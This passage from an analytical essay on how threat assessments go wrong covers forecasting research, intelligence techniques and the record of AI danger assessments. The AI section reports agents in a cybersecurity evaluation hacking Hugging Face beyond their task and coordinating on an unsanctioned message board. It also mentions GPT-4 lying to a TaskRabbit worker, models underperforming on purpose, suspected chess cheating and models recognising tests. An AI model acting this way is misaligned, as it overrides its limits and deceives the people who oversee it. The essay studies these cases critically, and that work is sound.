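| An attack by drone, container bomb, sabotage or other means with "no attack" | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| The same list with specific reasons why no attack might happen | 4 | 16 | 20% |

The analyst has the same information about the terrorists in every row. The estimate rises in the second row because the analyst has imagined only the attack in more detail. It falls back in the third row when the analyst also considers that police might arrest the plotters or that their leaders might prefer another target. Most threat assessments resemble the second row, because agencies that ask for attack scenarios seldom ask for equally detailed accounts of how an attack might not happen.

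Tversky and Koehler also found that the probabilities people assign to competing hypotheses add up to even more than 100% when the evidence is compatible with several of them. Intelligence is often ambiguous in this way. Metal tubes that could be used in a centrifuge or a rocket support both explanations, but an analyst who considers only centrifuges will count all of that support toward a nuclear program.

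### Tests on doctors

Both psychologists helped test the theory on medical judgments, which resemble intelligence estimates because experts must quickly interpret unclear signs. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two infections. All knew that she had only one condition and that their figures should add up to 100%.

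The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Those with the long list gave the same possibilities an average total of 69%, and their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the short-list group. The long list probably improved the estimates, since appendicitis is a common cause of such pain and some doctors had apparently overlooked it. Unpacking can therefore correct a failure of imagination.

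The effect was worse among 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University, who read about a 67-year-old man in the hospital after a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: that he would die in the hospital, die later that year, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164%. All four groups overestimated the frequencies in the medical literature. The physicians are very unlikely to have forgotten that a patient might live or die, so they were probably giving extra weight to the outcome they were asked about.

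When there were only two outcomes, the estimates no longer added up to more than 100%. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, half put the patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78% on average, and the other half put his chance of dying there at 21%. Redelmeier and colleagues concluded that people overestimate any possibility a question specifies, whether or not they are asked to judge it. This does not explain why the officials in Friedman's survey tended to agree with two opposite statements.

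A longer list can also change what people do. The researchers described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. Some read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", while others read a list that added four more serious conditions. Of those who saw only sinusitis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who saw the longer list, even though the students could have thought of the other conditions themselves.

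### Scenarios and political experts

Consultants sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence. They have clients work through a wide range of futures, hoping to make them less attached to the one they expect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this on experts whose political forecasts he had been collecting. One exercise covered the possible breakup of Canada, and another covered Japan's economy.

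In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins summarizes the Canadian exercise from Tetlock's 2005 book. The experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes initially added up to 100%. After the experts considered more detailed scenarios, which combined election results, referendums, economic downturns and degrees of hostility between the two sides, their probabilities added up to an average of 158%.

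Tetlock had divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but the exercise affected them most, raising their totals to an average of 209%. According to Econlib (2006), it most affected foxes who specialized in the subject. Hedgehogs were protected because they readily dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theories. An agency choosing people to imagine new threats would probably want well-informed foxes, who are also the most likely to end up with inflated probabilities.

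Scaling all the figures down so that they total 100% may not correct the forecasts. Tetlock's experts did this, and the foxes' forecasts were still less accurate than their original ones, and no better than the hedgehogs'. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada will stay together and a 20% chance that it will break up. After working through several ways it could break up, the expert gives them 78% in total and leaves the 80% unchanged. Scaling both figures down to total 100% makes the chance of a breakup 49%, up from the original 20%.

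The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the impossible totals. The exercise raised the probabilities of events that did not happen, so it was bound to reduce measured accuracy. It would have done better on that measure if Canada had broken up, and in 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point. But no outcome could have justified probabilities that added up to 158% when only one of the possibilities could occur.

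### When examples make a threat seem less likely

Later experiments showed that support theory's claims were too strong. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students in Britain and the United States a series of questions. One was about a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate "some types of pets", while others were given "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets".

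All three questions are about the same event, because "some other types" covers everything the examples leave out. Across all the questions, the average estimate was 56% with no example, 57% with a fitting one such as tarantulas, and 45% with a poor one such as horses. Students who had only memorized the poor examples beforehand gave the usual estimates, so these examples lowered estimates only when they were part of the question.

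*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that naming typical examples of a category did not change people's estimates of its likelihood, but naming atypical ones lowered them. For example, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease". The paper suggests that people judge a broad category by its most typical members. An atypical example can take the place of a typical one, and if it seems unlikely, the whole category does too.

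The variety of the examples matters too. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai ran four experiments with 1,115 people. One question asked how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to a European city soon. Overall, people gave higher estimates when the examples were varied, such as Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki, than when they were similar, such as Warsaw, Budapest and Prague.

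A report that warns of "a satellite-guided balloon, a poisoned reservoir or some other attack" might therefore make readers less worried about attacks in general. But in most of these later studies, people gave one probability to an entire list. Tetlock's experts and the physicians in Tel Aviv gave each possibility its own probability, and their totals were far too high. Threat assessors often judge scenarios separately too, with a different analyst or paragraph for each.

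### The incentive to overwarn

Analysts may have reason to exaggerate a threat even when their own beliefs about it are accurate. Tetlock and Mellers (*Judging political judgment*, 2014) point out that failing to predict a big event usually brings more blame than predicting one that does not happen. They joke that an analyst whose only mistake was missing World War III should not expect public acclaim.

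The Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts, shows how strong this incentive could be. In its simplest form, the penalty is the square of the forecast's distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An analyst who believes an attack has a 10% chance minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 10%. Reporting 30% raises the expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.13.

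Now suppose critics punish an underestimate of an attack that happens 19 times as severely as an equally large overestimate of one that does not. If p is the probability the analyst believes, the best one to report is:

r = 19p / (19p + 1 − p)

An analyst who believes an attack is 10% likely reports r = 68%, so the analyst can be perfectly calibrated in private and still report an attack as more likely than not. No real analyst does this calculation, and the ratio of 19 is made up, but the example shows that unequal blame can produce large exaggerations without any mistake in reasoning.

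### The Canadian forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014) provide some of the best evidence on real intelligence forecasts. They scored about 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts against what happened. The analysts distinguished well between events that happened and events that did not, and their probabilities were close to the actual frequencies. Their main fault was underconfidence, as their probabilities were too close to the middle of the scale. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) report in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that making the forecasts more extreme improved their calibration.

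Tetlock and Mellers doubt that these results apply to harder questions. The time horizon was under six months for 59% of the forecasts and under a year for 96%. More than half of the forecasts had almost perfect scores, which suggests that many questions were easy. Experts rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but only after the outcomes were known, when it is difficult to remember how uncertain things had seemed. Experts did much worse in Tetlock's earlier research, where many of the forecasts were for five or more years ahead.

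Underconfidence can look like threat inflation when the threat is unlikely. Underconfident analysts understate the probability of likely events and overstate that of unlikely ones. For example, if events they rate at 80% happen 90% of the time and events they rate at 20% happen 10% of the time, they will report an attack with a true chance of 10% as 20%. Analysts who feared missing a threat would raise the probability of the alarming outcome whether it was likely or not. To tell the two errors apart, graders would need to record which outcome of each question was the alarming one.

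The Canadian record is still a good reason not to assume that all intelligence analysts exaggerate. The Canadian analysts were forecasting as part of their job and knew that others would hold them accountable, while the overconfident officials in Friedman's survey had nothing at stake.

### Techniques required by law

In 2004, after the failures over 9/11 and Iraq, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which required intelligence agencies to use alternative analysis. Mandel and Tetlock describe this as a mandate for structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods meant to protect analysts from their own biases. A directive from the Director of National Intelligence later required analysts to "employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias." Many other countries adopted similar methods.

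The agencies had hardly tested these techniques. Mandel and Tetlock think they spread because influential insiders endorsed them and nobody wanted to fall behind. Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who did the most to develop them, had warned analysts for years against favoring evidence that confirmed their beliefs. But when colleagues suggested an experiment on his best-known technique in 2010, he asked whether common sense wasn't enough. If a test did not exactly reproduce how the agencies used the technique, he wrote, he would be "inclined to ignore it and stick with my common sense judgment."

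That technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks in each cell how consistent the evidence is with the explanation. This forces the analyst to consider more than one explanation and to look for evidence against each. If CIA analysts had filled in such a table honestly for Iraq's aluminum tubes, it would have included a column for the explanation that the tubes were for artillery rockets.

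The weak point is the word "consistent", which analysts may interpret differently. One may take it to mean how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true, another how likely the explanation is given the evidence, and a third only whether the two seem to fit. The tubes were consistent with both centrifuges and rockets, so a simple table would give each a check mark. If a rocket program was 50 times more likely than a centrifuge program to order tubes of those exact dimensions, the table would omit the most important fact about them.

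In a 2018 experiment, Mandel and colleagues asked intelligence analysts to judge the probabilities of several hypotheses. Some were trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method for considering more possibilities, and told to use it, while others from the same group reasoned however they liked. The analysts using ACH were significantly more prone to unpacking effects, so the method had made their probabilities less coherent.

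ACH may also be meant to correct a bias that analysts don't have to any great degree. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports that earlier experiments found little evidence of confirmation bias among British analysts, some of whom seemed to reason in more sophisticated ways than ACH prescribes. These experiments give no reason to think that ACH improves discrimination, though they don't show that it never helps.

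Mandel and Tetlock worry about a different drawback of general warnings about bias, which is that analysts who hear only about the dangers of overconfidence will become underconfident. That would change what they report without improving what they know. The Canadian analysts were already too cautious, so such a warning would probably have made their forecasts worse. A useful correction has to start by measuring which way a group errs and by how much.

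Structured techniques can also hide disagreement. Many intelligence services grade a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6. When the two grades conflicted, analysts in one study differed widely on how likely the information was to be accurate. Curveball was such a case, since his story was technically plausible but nobody could vouch for him. Supervisors have similar trouble applying the standards written after 9/11 and Iraq. Research by Marcoci and colleagues, summarized in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, found that scoring a report reliably required at least three raters.

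Former intelligence officials Lowenthal and Marks go further in *Is U.S. Intelligence Analysis as Good as It Gets?* (2015), arguing that analytic standards written into law have no effect on analysts. They don't test this claim, but if they are right, the 2004 law cannot have caused an overcorrection either.

### Devil's advocates and red teams

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whatever it is. Whether this improves estimates depends on how much more persuasive the advocate is when the prevailing view is wrong. Suppose an agency makes 100 estimates, of which 80 are right, and a skilled advocate changes its mind 30% of the time whether the estimate is right or wrong. The advocate will correct 6 of the 20 wrong estimates and spoil 24 of the 80 right ones. To correct more estimates than it spoils, the advocate would have to succeed more than four times as often against wrong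 estimates as against right ones.

That is possible if the advocate finds evidence that others have missed, which would improve discrimination. An advocate who relies on clever argument only pushes estimates away from the prevailing view. After a missed threat, that view is usually the reassuring one, so the advocate will push toward alarm. The Senate committee advised choosing outside reviewers with a broad range of opinions, which would make a push in one direction less likely.

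A red team usually produces a detailed scenario of an attack. Support theory suggests that reading the scenario may make an attack seem likelier, even if the red team has shown only that one is possible. Collins thinks advocates of red teams should consider the results of Tetlock's scenario exercises. But red teams can also give investigators something to look for, such as al-Qaeda's need for trained pilots, and what the investigators find can help distinguish real threats from false ones.

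### Numbers and averages

In 1951 the agencies warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would invade Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, who helped run the estimates, later asked the colleagues who had worked on them what the phrase meant. As Mandel and Tetlock recount, their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

Replacing such phrases with numbers makes a change in an estimate easier to see. Readers may not notice when an agency's wording for the same danger goes from "possible" to "a serious possibility" after a scandal, but if its estimate goes from 10% to 30%, they can ask what new evidence there is. Numbers also let managers check whether the probabilities of competing scenarios add up to more than 100%. They do not prevent exaggeration, and they do not by themselves improve discrimination, because an analyst who writes 30% knows no more than before.

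A number such as 60% often looks more precise than the judgment behind it, as critics complain. The solution is to find out how precise analysts' judgments are, which requires numerical estimates that can be scored.

Once analysts state their probabilities as numbers, an agency can correct them statistically. If analysts are consistently underconfident, a manager can move their probabilities away from 50%. This makes the probabilities more accurate but leaves discrimination unchanged, because the events stay in the same order from least to most likely. Averaging several analysts' estimates can also improve discrimination, since their errors partly cancel out. In the 2018 ACH experiment, accuracy improved substantially when the researchers made each analyst's probabilities coherent and then combined them. Combining estimates helps less if the analysts share the same mistake, as most did about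 Iraq.

### Keeping score

According to *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014), U.S. intelligence agencies had never systematically measured the accuracy of their estimates. The agencies investigated conspicuous failures and reviewed whether analysts followed proper methods, but neither practice shows how often estimates are right. If agencies investigate only failures, a good analyst who was unlucky on one important question also has no record of accuracy to point to.

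Lowenthal and Marks cite a review by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, which found that U.S. intelligence had called events correctly about three times out of four. That figure means little unless we know how confident the agencies were. Their record would be excellent if they had given each judgment a 75% chance of being right, but poor if they had presented them all as near certainties.

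Government-sponsored forecasting tournaments have shown that scoring forecasts is practical. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a U.S. research agency, supported five university teams that competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining forecasts. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that one team, the Good Judgment Project, studied over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. Tetlock and Mellers, who led that team, report that it won the tournament and that its best groups had Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts.

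The tournaments also allowed randomized experiments. In Edge (2015), Tetlock says that about an hour of training improved forecasts by about 10%, though he thinks practice matters more in the long run. In *Better forecasting*, Collins says that some volunteers learned probabilistic reasoning and others learned to develop scenarios. The scenario lessons taught people to make the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 100%, which would guard against the impossible totals in Tetlock's Canadian exercise.

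Scoring helps analysts learn which of their methods improve discrimination. Tetlock and Mellers contrast this with the cruder lesson agencies take from a scandal, which is not to repeat the last mistake. But a poorly designed scoring system could reward analysts for avoiding hard questions, so judges should rate each question's difficulty before anyone knows the answer.

Accuracy scores are least informative about the rare disasters that worry governments most. If a kind of disaster happens in 1% of cases, a forecaster who always says 1% will have an average Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always says 0% will have an average of 0.01. The second forecaster has dismissed the danger, yet it would take a very large number of cases to show which was better. Agencies can partly get around this by scoring forecasts of earlier steps that happen more often than the disaster, such as whether a country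 will test a missile engine by a certain date.

### Base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. In Tetlock's research, experts did worse than simple formulas that assumed the recent past would continue. Collins concludes that political observers who know the base rates would do better if they just predicted the most common outcome.

Analysts who start from a base rate are less swayed by a vivid story, because they have to ask how many similar stories came true. Starting there may also reduce unpacking effects, since Tversky and Koehler found that people's judgments were more coherent when they estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. A manager could ask how many of the last 100 countries to buy such equipment were building a bomb, instead of asking how likely one country is to be building one.

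A base rate can separate a dangerous group of cases from a safer one, but it gives every case within a group the same probability, so analysts need specific evidence to tell which suspicious factory is hiding something. Policymakers most want a warning when the usual pattern is about to break. The Gates panel's base rate for missile flight tests, for example, proved a poor guide to North Korea.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

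In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand what result would count against each side. Tetlock and Mellers recommend it for intelligence disputes because policymakers with opposing views would find it harder to dismiss a result they had agreed to accept. They also want agencies to acknowledge that some disputes are about values, such as how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss, and a test can't settle those.

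In the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes, the CIA and the Energy Department could have written down how close a match with the Italian rocket Iraq had copied would count as evidence for rockets, and how poor a match would count as evidence for centrifuges, before they made the comparison. Team B and the CIA likewise never agreed on an observation that would have shown either side to be wrong.

Of these remedies, this one aims most directly at discrimination, because it sends people to look for evidence that would distinguish a real threat from an apparent one. It works only if they can find that evidence in time to use it. Tetlock (2025) and his coauthors have examined the limits of adversarial collaboration in debates about AI risk, where some of the feared outcomes are unprecedented or may be decades away. Opponents can agree on what to watch for in the next few years, but they may expect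 much the same events by then and still disagree about what comes later.

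## Have assessments of AI danger been too high or too low so far?

The few assessments of AI danger that can be compared with later events have been too high in some cases and too low in others. Early warnings suggested that some kinds of misuse were closer than they turned out to be, while some assessments in 2026 lagged behind what AI was already doing inside the companies that build it.

### A language model held back

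In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user gave it. The company published a small version but withheld the largest because, it said, people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It based this concern on how well the model wrote, since nobody outside the company had yet had a chance to misuse it. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

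Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger versions one at a time. By August, two computer scientists had published their own copy of the full-sized model. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

News stories reported that OpenAI thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but the company had not gone that far. It had listed what people could do with the model without estimating how likely they were to do it. Readers could still reasonably conclude that the danger was near, but for GPT-2 it apparently was not. Better models brought the danger closer. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models, though the models had not helped any of them gain a much larger audience. The 2019 warning described the right kind of misuse, but several years early. Delaying the release did little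 harm, so it may have been reasonable even if misuse was unlikely.

### Help with biological weapons

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 of a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would be able to fill in all the missing steps for a large biological attack. Many more people could then carry one out. Anthropic and outside specialists had found that existing models could already supply some of those steps, though unreliably. Amodei gave a timeframe, but "substantial" could mean almost any probability. He was also predicting what AI would be able to do, so a lack of attacks would not prove him wrong.

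Early experiments tested knowledge and planning on paper. In January 2024 OpenAI reported that biology experts who used GPT-4 scored about 0.9 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than experts with only the internet. Students gained about 0.25 points, and neither difference was statistically significant.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with work in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that resembled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The others had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the procedures.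 The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the forecasters had been right, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have succeeded. Four did, compared with five of the 76 without it. The forecasters were also too optimistic about the group without AI, so part of their mistake was underestimating how hard laboratory work is for beginners. Models gave useful step-by-step help with growing cells, but in another task they often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

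The trial may have missed a real effect of AI, since its result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but not against a modest one.

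The study by Hong and colleagues cannot show what later models can do. They note that newer biology tools make fewer errors with DNA sequences, where participants had trouble, and they warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. A trained biologist might also have caught mistakes that novices missed. But participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project, all of which would make a real attempt harder.

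In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for biological risk, which concerns help with known kinds of weapons. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. These judgments are consistent with the trial, because they concern much newer models and because a company may add safeguards when it cannot rule a danger out, even if it hasn't shown that novices would succeed. The trial also covered only the first weeks of the period Amodei had named, so it cannot settle whether he was right.

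### How fast AI was speeding up research

AI companies worry that if AI takes over much of their research, models could improve faster than people can test or control them. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

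In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. That spring, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, reviewed the argument. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic had missed the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research itself. This was a failure of imagination on a small scale, because Anthropic had considered whether AI could replace its researchers but not what would follow if it only made them much faster.

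Anthropic's next report, in August, did address acceleration. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reported the company's public position that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below a factor of two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

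A best estimate of 1.97 leaves a large chance that the true figure is above two. If there was an 80% chance that it lay between 1.3 and 3, with 1.97 near the middle, the chance that it exceeded two would be about 48%. Anthropic's public statement was defensible as a best guess, but readers could not tell how close the guess was to the threshold. The public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate also left out analysts' doubts, though that omission made the danger look greater.

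METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Anthropic may therefore have understated how fast its research was accelerating, but METR did not find that the company had understated the immediate danger.

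The same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Brinsa recounts, most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

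Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later increase look larger than it was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that METR meant progress on well-specified tasks.

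Independent researchers had also expected less acceleration, so if Anthropic's estimate was too low, its interest in looking safe may not be the reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organization, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

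### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running in separate environments had used an unsanctioned message board (Greenblatt, 2026).

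Earlier assessments treated this sort of danger as real but mostly in the future. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, published in September 2025, said OpenAI had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly start "significantly harmful scheming," or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. OpenAI called this "a future risk category" and expected the potential for harm to grow as AI took on more complex tasks. An attack during an evaluation ten months later does not strictly contradict the statement, which covered deployed models and gave no date, but the statement would have led many readers to expect more time before such an attack.

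METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had come closer to anticipating the danger. It assessed the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control, so assessors had imagined the general threat. Yet Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the later investigation, titled her essay about the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and called it "a major warning shot." She had evidently thought such an event unlikely at that point, but her surprise does not show what probability she would have given it beforehand.

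Tests could miss such behavior, perhaps partly because they include too few agents. Suppose one agent in 500 would start something harmful. A test of 60 agents would find no such agent 89% of the time, but a group of 1,200 would have a 91% chance of containing at least one. If agents can copy one another, one may be enough to spread the behavior. A low rate in tests of single agents is therefore poor evidence of how large groups will behave.

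### The dispute over exaggeration

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new tools. They called catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend with disastrous results, by far the most speculative risk they discussed. They also distinguished what a model can do in a test from what it changes in the world. The laboratory trial supports this distinction, because models that had done well on biology tests helped beginners less than forecasters had expected.

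Critics who see complacency reply that AI can speed up AI research before the rest of society adopts it. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI has not increased. In her simple model, they would have to work about ten times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about 12 times. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

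Like the Rumsfeld Commission's five-year timeline, that forecast depends on a condition, and a reader who forgets the condition will find it far more alarming. Cotra calls her estimate of the researchers' speedup very uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that METR measured well-specified tasks and that faster progress inside a company need not change the outside world equally fast. Their argument is weaker against a danger that arises inside the company, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to be widely adopted first.

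*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticized the evidence for scheming in particular. It compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes until one of them, Herb Terrace, reviewed his recordings and found that trainers had unknowingly prompted a chimpanzee to make the right signs. The paper argued that work on scheming has similar problems: reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation.

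One of their examples is the well-known story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him so that he would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In another study, models performed badly on dangerous questions after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. In a third, researchers counted some unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat, although the model could have just played badly.

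Defenders of this research accept much of the criticism, especially that any study of how often models misbehave needs controls. But they say one clear example can be enough to show that a failure is possible. If a company says its model always follows certain rules, one violation proves the company wrong. Such an example justifies adding a threat to the list of possible ones, but a reader who takes it as a sign of how often the threat will occur is inflating it. Defenders also say that talking about a model's goals can help people predict what it will do in a given role. Among the critics, Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because the risks should be taken seriously.

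One of their objections is that researchers often design a scenario to tempt the model. That objection does not apply to the July break-in, because hacking an outside company was not part of the task OpenAI had set. The explanation may still be mundane, such as training that rewarded high scores, but the break-in would have been just as harmful.

Some people who run these tests doubt their own results. Apollo Research wrote in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* that it had advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 and was still unsure whether that advice had been "adequate or overly cautious." Apollo also expected the most capable models to recognize more often when they were being tested, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

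*Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two errors in one project. The scoring program counted an empty file as a violation before the model had done anything, which made OpenAI's o1 seem to behave much worse when told that nobody was evaluating it. Of the 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives. The program also made Claude Opus 4.6 look nearly indifferent to a harmful plan, because it counted only secret responses and Claude usually objected openly. The post calls this a false negative, although the program missed good behavior rather than a danger. Reading a few transcripts would have exposed both errors. Fixing them could have made the test better at telling real threats from apparent ones without changing the warning threshold.

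### Why the record is hard to score

If a company blocks dangerous requests and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the warning may have been wrong. Hong and colleagues partly avoided this problem by turning the models' filters off. Companies' records are less clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters failed to cover contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anyone who assumed the filters worked everywhere would have underestimated the exposure, whether or not a contractor tried to misuse a model.

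New models also appear before researchers can finish studying the old ones, so even accurate findings can mislead readers who apply them to current models. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended. METR's review of Anthropic's February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not Claude Mythos Preview, which had already appeared. Its November review covered models as of July 15, almost four months earlier.

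Many assessments also lack a date or a probability. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Readers could tell that the company was more worried, but not whether it thought the risk had doubled or grown tenfold. A single year without a catastrophe would not show which rating was more accurate.

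Companies can also gain from both alarm and reassurance. Warning that a model is dangerously capable advertises its power to investors and customers, while finding that its risk is low lets the company keep selling it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that AI able to build its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for." The code figure is consistent with the August report's claim that research was not yet twice as fast, because code is only one input to research, but the two leave very different impressions. Companies do sometimes publish things that make them look bad. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an often critical commentary, credits the company with voluntarily disclosing alarming information.

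Outside assessors face pressures too. Summerfield and colleagues warn that researchers who worry about AI may see the dangers they expect. A well-known skeptic has similar reasons to see false alarms. METR depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

Well-known cases such as GPT-2 and the July break-in, like the intelligence failures that agencies chose to investigate, are not a fair sample. They can show that assessors have both overestimated and underestimated AI danger, but not which error is more common.

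## How can AI assessors consider more threats without overstating them?

Some assessments of AI danger have been too high and others too low, so assessors cannot correct their errors just by becoming more or less alarmed. They need to consider more threats without making any seem more likely, or lowering the bar for acting on them, merely by considering them. Taking the nine steps below in order would help. Each guards against a fault in one of the historical cases, and each has a drawback.

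| Step | Fault it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List threats without giving probabilities | Before 9/11, officials imagined suicide hijackings, thought them unlikely and took the idea no further | Trivial threats compete with serious ones for attention |
| 2. Mark each threat as observed, inferred or only conceivable | Team B suggested that a Soviet anti-submarine system nobody had seen might already be in use | Readers may ignore anything marked "conceivable" |
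| 3. Estimate the total before its parts | Tetlock's experts gave Canada's possible futures probabilities that added up to 158% | A low first guess can hold later estimates down |
| 4. Write down what would lower the estimate | Analysts took Iraq's denials and missing weapons as signs of concealment | A company can aim for the named result without removing the danger |
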